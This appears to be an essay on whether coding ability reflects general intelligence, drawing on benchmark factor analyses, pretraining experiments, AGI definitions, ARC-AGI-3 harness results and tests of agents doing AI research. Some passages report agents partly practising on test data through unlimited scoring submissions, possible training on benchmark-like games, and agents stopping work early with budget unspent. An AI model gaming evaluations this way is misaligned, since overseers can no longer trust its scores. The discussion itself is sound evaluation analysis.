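If programming is a separate skill, some models should be much better at it than their other abilities would suggest. Researchers can look for this in tables of benchmark scores, with one row per model and one column per test. They usually use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

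A simple case shows what the result means. Take *p* tests, scale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, and suppose that every pair has the same positive correlation *r*. The first component is then an equal-weighted sum. Adding up the scores gives a variance of *p* + *p*(*p* − 1)*r*, and scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides this by *p*. The total variance of the tests is *p*, so the first component's share is

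share = (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*

With 20 tests and *r* = 0.5, the component explains 52.5% of the variation. Explaining half the variation therefore requires only moderate correlations between individual tests.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that the first component in its analysis explained about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Coding tests had much the same weights in this component as other tests. Aider polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, had a weight of 0.29, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.28 for a set of competition mathematics problems. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix reported faults in real software, was a little lower at 0.23.

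The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data, and it was not a coding factor. Its largest positive weights were on tests of office work, using a computer's desktop and building factories in a video game. It had negative weights on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The "Claudiness" in the title refers to this component, which a colleague recognised as "Claude" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's.

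The first component doesn't prove that a single ability lies behind the scores. Another analysis, Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones. Epoch warns that benchmarks spanning long periods tend to show higher correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose, for example, that models from 2023 average 20 points on both a coding test and a law test, and an equal number of models from 2026 average 80 on both. Within each year, scores on the two tests vary independently with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation across all the models is 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9, even though a model's coding score doesn't help predict its law score among models from the same year.

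Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar tables of scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines all the scores, so they rise together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had not made a similar effort.

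Later work with more components still didn't produce a coding factor. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human*, fitted human test-takers alongside the models and estimated four abilities for each, which it named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software work, and a benchmark of remote freelance jobs were among the tests that best defined the agentic axis. Programming over many steps seems to have more in common with other long tasks than with a purely code-related skill.

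Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one. But only 6% of the table was filled in, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities unless the lab added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve. The choice of four is therefore less certain than the finding that four abilities predict scores better than one.

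The lab's model also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. If programming is AI-complete, it is more natural to assume that a hard programming task needs several abilities at once, and that a system lacking any one of them will fail. The lab tried a model with this assumption, but the calculation didn't converge, and the scores can't yet test this form of Hall's claim.

Earlier studies also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found only one. Such results depend heavily on which tests and models the researchers include. None of the four analyses found a separate factor for coding, which counts against it being a separate skill. But they can't show whether developers improved coding and the other abilities through the same work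 or different work.

### Does training on code improve anything else?

Researchers can test whether programming is a separate skill or needs general intelligence by changing a model's training data and seeing which of its abilities change. If programming relies on general reasoning, training on code might improve the model's reasoning in other areas.

For several years, the evidence suggested that training on code improved a model's general reasoning. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) lists studies in which models trained on code beat text-only models at reasoning, even on problems written in ordinary language. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports one popular explanation, that code is more consistent and less ambiguous than natural language and builds large structures from small parts.

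Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) summarise two relevant results in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. Ma and colleagues (2024) found that pretraining on mixed code and text improved logical, scientific, analogical and legal reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) got the best overall performance when about a quarter of the training data was code, but performance on tasks that need knowledge fell severely when code made up more than three quarters.

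Zhao and colleagues suspected that "code" in such studies included two different things. A file from a software repository is nearly all code, but a tutorial or a scientific notebook mixes code with explanations in words. The researchers built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and separated standalone code, with its comments removed, from mixtures of code and text. Then they trained models from scratch with and without the standalone code. Both versions included the mixtures, and the version without standalone code used proportionally more of everything else to keep the total amount of training the same.

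Training on standalone code greatly improved programming but lowered overall performance on mathematics tests by 14.38%. Most of the drop was in hard mathematics, and scores on simple word problems changed little. Scores also fell on HellaSwag, which tests predicting how everyday scenes continue, and on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. Zhao and colleagues think the benefits reported earlier came at least partly from material that mixes code with reasoning in words.

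Each token of code replaced a token of something else, sometimes mathematics, so the experiment measures whether code was a better use of a fixed number of tokens. The loss therefore doesn't mean that training on code makes a model worse at mathematics. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen to a model trained without code, since both versions were trained on the mixtures.

Transfer from mathematics to programming was stronger in some cases. Including mathematical data raised scores on competitive programming by up to 37.11% but lowered scores on reasoning about code by as much as 17.30%. These opposite effects suggest that programming may not be a single skill. When the researchers replaced some of the mathematical data with more structured, step-by-step examples, scores on hard mathematics improved and programming scores fell by only about 1%.

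These trade-offs may depend on model size. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources. In the smaller models, a mixture that improved one test often lowered scores on others in the same category, such as common sense. In the larger models, scores within a category tended to rise together. This would make sense if larger models rely more on shared abilities. However, none of the 20 tests measured programming, so the study doesn't show whether coding scores would rise with the rest.

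The newest experiment, *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026), varied only 30% of the pretraining data to test what helps code. Fourteen of 27 tasks responded detectably to training on that same task, but the kinds of task that were easiest to teach did not transfer best to code. To improve coding, the paper recommends keeping the most closely matching data dominant and limiting the share of synthetic material. If one general ability were behind all these tasks, the choice of data should matter less than these results suggest.

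### Which predictions held

Yudkowsky was right that machines could get far in programming while lacking abilities that people take for granted. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports two tests from the summer of 2026. In MirrorCode, models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. In EBR-bench, models play a complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch saw little evidence that they learned from experience. A person who could rebuild the programs would almost certainly get better at the game with practice.

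His explanation has held up less well. No one built a special sense for code into the models, and programming isn't clearly the ability that has advanced furthest. The Policy Lab estimates that by August 2026 the best models had passed every group of human experts on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but had only just reached the level of skilled generalists on the agentic axis, which includes software work. The comparison is rough because the human scores on the agentic axis come from only a few measurements, but it doesn't suggest that machines have a special aptitude for code.

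Hall was right that programming from ordinary requests depends on broad abilities, and the fact that mathematical data improves competitive programming also suggests this. His stronger claim, that a machine needs general intelligence to program, is false if "programming" covers the tasks that coding agents already complete, unless those agents count as generally intelligent. He could answer that he meant all of programming, including inventing new concepts, and a score of 56% is consistent with that answer. But in that case, much paid programming is not AI-complete.

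He was also wrong to expect an AI to know no more about specialist subjects than an average person. The Policy Lab reports that skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is below chance, while experts in the field score 81% and the best model scores 95%. The lab attributes such results more to broad recall than to an ability to do science. They do not contradict Hall's distinction between bookkeeping and the conceptual part of the work, since an AI that knows thousands of specialist techniques may still be a poor judge of which to change. Anthropic reports a similar gap between carrying out a specified experiment and choosing one.

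## Whether a coding agent belongs to research on general intelligence

One test of whether a coding agent belongs to research on general intelligence is what its makers are trying to build. Another is how much the finished system can do. Both tests used to put coding tools outside the field, but their answers are now less clear.

### AGI as the name of a field

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a discussion of automated military production. It caught on after about 2002, when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007 and includes Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* as a chapter.

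Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that most AI researchers worked on narrow AI, such as programs for chess, medical diagnosis or theorem proving. The projects in their book aimed to build a program that could solve complex problems in many areas, had some understanding and control of itself, and could learn to solve problems its builders had not anticipated.

Nobody had yet built a generally intelligent program, so a project belonged to the field because of its aim. This criterion worked well enough in 2007, when projects with that aim had little in common with those built for a single task. A better chess program didn't help anyone prove theorems, and the people who sold chess programs didn't need them to. Since then, according to Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind, human-level AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

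### Companies that pursue general intelligence through code

Some companies now describe coding as their route to general intelligence. Reflection AI's *A Path to Superintelligence* proposes building a superintelligent autonomous coding system first, then using it as the blueprint for every other kind of work on a computer. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, calls this "the root node problem of our lifetime" in *Partnering with Reflection*, a post by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. A root node is the point in a tree diagram from which everything else branches.

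Reflection's first product was Asimov, a coding agent. According to SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns from more than just code* (2025), Asimov reads a company's emails, Slack messages and project notes as well as its code to work out why a program does what it does. This makes sense for a coding tool because the purpose of code often lies outside the code, but it also requires the tool to understand more than code.

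Poolside, which Jason Warner and Eiso Kant founded in 2023, has described software development as its path to AGI. It trains models on the results of running the code they write, which checks each attempt automatically.

OpenAI wants its agents to automate AI research. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. It also reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI has opened a laboratory for self-improving AI.

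These plans could fail for different reasons. Reflection expects its method of building a coding agent to carry over to other work, but it may not carry over to work that has no equivalent of running tests on code. OpenAI expects its agents to do the research that leads to general intelligence, so its plan depends more on the agents' research judgement.

### Why the aim does not settle the question

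One model can serve several aims at once. OpenAI offers GPT-6.1 Sol both in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports its results on coding, complex documents, computer use and scientific research. Someone could use the model to fix an export button while an AI researcher uses it, with the same parameters, to prepare a training run. If aim were the criterion, the same model would be both inside and outside AGI research at the same time.

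A developer can change its aim without changing its systems. If OpenAI gave up on AGI tomorrow, its models could still do everything they can do today. And a tool sold for ordinary programming contributes to AI research as soon as someone in a laboratory uses it for that. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

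Companies also have reasons to exaggerate their aims. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that the latest very large seed investments went to start-ups focused on self-improvement. When investors pay for that ambition, a company may describe an ordinary coding product as a step towards superintelligence. Aims can change, too. Lightspeed, another investor in Reflection, says the company has built on its coding work since 2025 to develop open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks. That may be the second step of Reflection's plan, but if so, the company took it before anyone had built a superintelligent coding system.

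A company's aim is still useful to a forecaster because it affects what the company does with its gains. Yudkowsky's bondholder got richer every year only because he reinvested most of his interest. Suppose two companies have identical coding agents. One sells its agent to web developers and trains the successor on whatever they need. The other uses its agent to prepare its next model, uses scarce chips for experiments, and trains the successor to debug training runs, a skill with few paying customers. The feedback gain *k* is higher at the second company because it reinvests. A company's budget would show this better than its mission statement, particularly the share of computing power it uses for internal research and the kinds of tasks it trains its models on.

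### Three definitions, one coding agent

Judging a system by its breadth avoids these problems, but researchers have to agree on how to measure breadth. One example is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, in a harness that lets it write and run code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes it as a single model for software engineering, computer use, cybersecurity, science and professional work.

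François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights and averages in his formula, the core for any one task is

intelligence ~ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has already met. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Suppose two agents with the same priors become equally skilled in a newly invented programming language, one after 50 example programs and the other after 50,000. The agent that needed 50 is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. He rejected skill as a measure of intelligence because developers can raise it as far as they like with enough training data. Astra's record in ordinary programming is therefore weak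 evidence of intelligence under his definition, since language models train on enormous amounts of code.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates what a system can do now. It has separate scales for narrow and general systems. Apart from "no AI", the levels are emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), expert (the 90th percentile), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman (better than everyone). To be rated at a given level, a general system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI, although it was already competent at some tasks, such as simple coding.

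They also rate what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way, so a general model that a company sells only for coding is still general. Astra is plainly beyond "emerging" at many tasks, and "competent AGI" seems a reasonable guess, but the scheme has no agreed set of tests to confirm it.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a third approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a standard psychological theory of human abilities, they divide cognition into ten areas worth 10% each:

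- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

"A Definition of AGI" gives GPT-4 a general intelligence score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a system with a zero there can't get a total above 90%, however well it does elsewhere.

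Programming isn't one of the ten areas, so skill at it counts only through the abilities it draws on, such as reasoning and working memory. A coding agent can write notes to a file and read them later, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another.

| Definition | What it measures | Credit for programming skill | Likely verdict on Astra as a coding agent |
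|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Efficiency at learning new skills | Almost none, if the skill comes from training on code | Depends on how fast it learns unfamiliar tasks |
| Morris and colleagues | Present performance on a wide range of tasks | One task, or group of tasks, among many | General, perhaps competent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities | Indirect only | Below AGI if it can't store long-term memories |

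Most of the disagreement is about learning. A coding agent's parameters don't change while it works, so it begins each project with the same knowledge unless the harness supplies notes from earlier ones. Morris and colleagues would count trouble with learning as one weakness alongside many possible strengths. Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct up to ten points for missing long-term memory storage, while Chollet would treat poor learning as decisive.

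Another possible test is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, and that the published scores do not establish whether the model meets that definition.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

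Chollet also co-founded ARC Prize, which publishes tests based on his definition. In the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, a system plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. It must find out what its actions do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result and capping it at 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. The human reference at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A player who finished every level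 with 44% more actions than the reference would get about that score, since (1/1.44)² is 0.48.

At the launch in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra's results followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses on a set of games that developers can't see in advance:

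| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could complete the games, and it calls Astra's result a material milestone.

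The paper does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks. The scoring also leaves out part of Chollet's definition, because it counts the actions a system takes within a game but not the experience the system gained in training.

That omission matters because developers may have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules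 in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. OpenAI also released Astra after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to its score.

### Is the generality in the model or the harness?

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the record gets too long, the adapter summarises it (compaction) instead of cutting off the oldest part.

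OpenAI found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, lost its private reasoning after every action in the official harness and had to work out the game again each time. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also do badly at these games. Sol could also no longer see its earliest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

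Comparing the two harnesses could suggest that Astra's result came from the software around it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. It also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got its score in the Standard harness.

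A fairer comparison changes one thing at a time. In the Standard harness, going from Sol to Astra raises the best score from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 points. Keeping Astra and changing the harness adds another 37. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3%, so those features can't explain 99.9% by themselves. (The games were not the same, so this last comparison is only approximate.)

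Whether a harness casts doubt on the model depends on what the harness contributes. Researchers at Duke University built one by hand for a known game, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it. On an unfamiliar game, the model scored 0%. Most of the intelligence behind the 97.1% evidently came from the people who built the harness. Chollet made a similar distinction after OpenAI's July results. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

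By that standard, most of the generality behind the 99.9% result comes from Astra. The Provider Adapter gives it a better memory but no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them in the Standard harness, where the model must decide what to write down. Deciding that is arguably part of intelligence, and Astra doesn't yet do it reliably.

Memory can also give an agent experience that the score doesn't count. Agno, a company that makes software for agents, let agents keep and share what they had learned about the public games. Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* lists a score of 96.15 for Sol in a "cold" run and 100 in two of three "warm" runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 96.42 in a run "seeded" from GPT-5.6. These are the company's own results on games that anyone can study. If the "warm" and "seeded" runs started with lessons from earlier ones, their scores are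 evidence of accumulated skill more than of fast learning.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run its own code. In one maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat, model the moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. Astra was a coding agent in the full sense here, but it used programming to deal with an unfamiliar world rather than to complete a programming task. That weakens the idea that coding is a narrow ability, at least where a short program can capture the rules.

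Even a reliable measure of breadth wouldn't show how much a system can contribute to building AI. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports OpenAI's livestream claim that Sol had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, meaning that it had carried out the later rounds of Luna's training. At the time, Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness partly explains that score, and a company's claim in a livestream is thin evidence, but a system could score low on a test of breadth and still help train another model. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* argues that, for the prospect of superintelligence, the label matters less than whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself.

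### A code model under European law

Regulators have to draw a boundary, and the European Union's AI Act bases it on breadth. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems or applications. A model can meet this definition and still fall far short of AGI. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, so a company can't avoid it by offering a general model only as a coding assistant.

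The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turn this into a rough test. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission gives special weight to language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

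Code is text, so a large code model would meet both conditions. For a typical language model, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, has about 15.5 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens:

6 × (15.5 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 9.3 × 10²²

That is just under the threshold. Its successor, StarCoder2, is about the same size but was trained on more than 4 trillion tokens, which puts it at well over 3.6 × 10²³. The two models have the same purpose but fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of the amount of training.

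The presumption can be wrong in either direction. One of the Commission's examples is a model that produces text and used 10²⁴ operations, but only transcribes speech, which is too narrow a range of tasks to count as general-purpose. The maker of a code model could make the same argument. It would be convincing if the model only turned short specifications into short functions, but much weaker if it could also explain code, discuss a bug report and draft documentation, as models trained on real software projects usually can. The guidelines aren't binding, and the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

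The Act also distinguishes a model from the system that contains it. A coding agent is such a system, and the term "general-purpose AI model" applies only to the model inside it. Switching Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 37 points on ARC-AGI-3, but it would not change Astra's status as a general-purpose model.

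## The skills of engineering and the skills of research

Researchers also test directly which parts of AI R&D a model can do. The tests differ mainly in how an agent can find out whether it is succeeding. In some, a program checks every attempt within minutes, while in others nobody knows whether the work is good until an expert reads it.

### Repairing code and making it faster

SWE-bench measures how well models fix reported bugs in real software. A fix counts if the project's own tests pass afterwards. According to Clark, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023, with Claude 2, to 93.9% in 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview.

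The last few points of that score mean little. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem version of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. If the 93.9% refers to this version, Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 that had faulty tests. It may have found the expected fixes on its own, or it may have seen them before.

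CORE-Bench shows a similar rise on a task closer to research. A model gets the code and data behind a published paper, and must rerun the code and answer questions about the output. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

Another of Anthropic's tests has no maximum score. The company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up was 2.9× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5× for Opus 4.5 in November, 30× for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52× for Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

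Speed-ups multiply, so a 52× speed-up is not 13 times as much work as a 4× one. If each further factor of four took a person as long as the first, reaching 52× would take between 11 and 23 hours. It would probably take longer, because the easiest savings are made first. The speed-up also depends on how wasteful the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains frontier models. The comparison between Claude models is sounder, because they all started from the same program.

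Somebody had already defined success in all these tests. To measure Claude on less clearly defined engineering work, Anthropic uses its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended sessions, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Another Claude model graded the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. Employees choose which tasks to give Claude, so part of the rise could come from a change in the tasks.

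### Post-training a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could handle post-training, the training that follows pretraining, on their own. Each agent gets a small base model (one that has only been pretrained), one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for training AI. It gets no starter code or training data. It must not train on the test questions or submit somebody else's model, and a language model checks for both. The benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests, for 28 combinations.

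In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions. It looked for a suitable public dataset, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. That attempt timed out after almost six hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and trained again on 30,000. After 9 hours and 20 minutes, the score had risen from zero to 37.3%. The calls to Claude cost $4.62.

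The overall result is a weighted average. Each test has a weight proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

where the official score belongs to the version that the model's own makers post-trained. Tests on which professional post-training brings only a small gain therefore count for more.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 23.2%. The untrained base models scored 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. Clark reports that the top agents had reached 25% to 28% by April, which he describes as about half the improvement that people achieve. At 28%, the fraction is (28 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5) = 0.47.

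This way of counting is generous to the agents, because base models often fail by not answering in the expected format. On one set of science questions they scored 8.5%, although guessing would get 25%. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples, without any training, the average rose to 18.1%. With 18.1% as the baseline, the agents' share of the improvement is (28 − 18.1)/(51.1 − 18.1) = 0.30.

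The official versions are also an imperfect comparison. Their makers used thousands of hours of chip time but had to produce a model that was good at many tasks, while an agent only has to raise one score. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software tools correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%.

Newer agents have come closer. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex, on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

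| Test | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Tool calls (BFCL) | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 44.8% |

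The untrained model averaged 4.5%, so Sol obtained 79% of the official improvement. This figure isn't directly comparable with the spring results, which are averages over four base models.

Including tool calls in the benchmark makes the agents look better than they are. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports that version 1.2 leaves them out, and it lists the new weights. With those weights, the scores in the table come to about 32% for Sol and 42% for the official version. The largest gap is in creative writing, where there is no exact answer and another model judges the text. But a model also grades the health advice, where the gap is only two points, so the lack of an exact answer can't fully explain the gap in creative writing.

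### A research problem with a score

Post-training follows familiar recipes, but in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Safety researchers care about this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The strong model, with 4 billion parameters, had to learn which of two chatbot replies is better. Its labels came from a model with half a billion parameters, which was often wrong. The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

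(student's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could share findings and code, recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. One of their methods, which recovered 0.75, checked how well each weak label fitted the strong model's internal grouping of similar examples and trained only on the better-fitting half.

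The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had far more hours. People chose the problem and how to score it, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, so they were partly practising on the test data.

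Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that when the team applied the two best methods to other subjects, the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The runner-up recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse.

The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which could easily be noise. The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective, while Wen and colleagues name one that had recovered 0.78 on the original task. Wen and colleagues suspect that their implementation was too simple. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents worked with.

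Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which made it unusually easy to automate. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can search for ideas when each result can be scored numerically, but weak evidence about research that lacks such a score.

### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how a language model's personas are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has shifted from the expected data. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

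Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate credit for chips, and its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The organisers intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

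The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses that the original authors found reasonable and close to their own first ideas, but abandoned them after tests too small to be conclusive. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. The agent working on tables discarded six approaches within fourteen hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "proof by example", and it didn't change its approach in the remaining 110 hours.

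Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other agents also stop early. According to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, somebody had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its ten hours were up.

The agents also had plenty of warning from AI reviewers, to which they could send drafts. One reviewer was a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The AI reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later raised, such as hand-picked test cases, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

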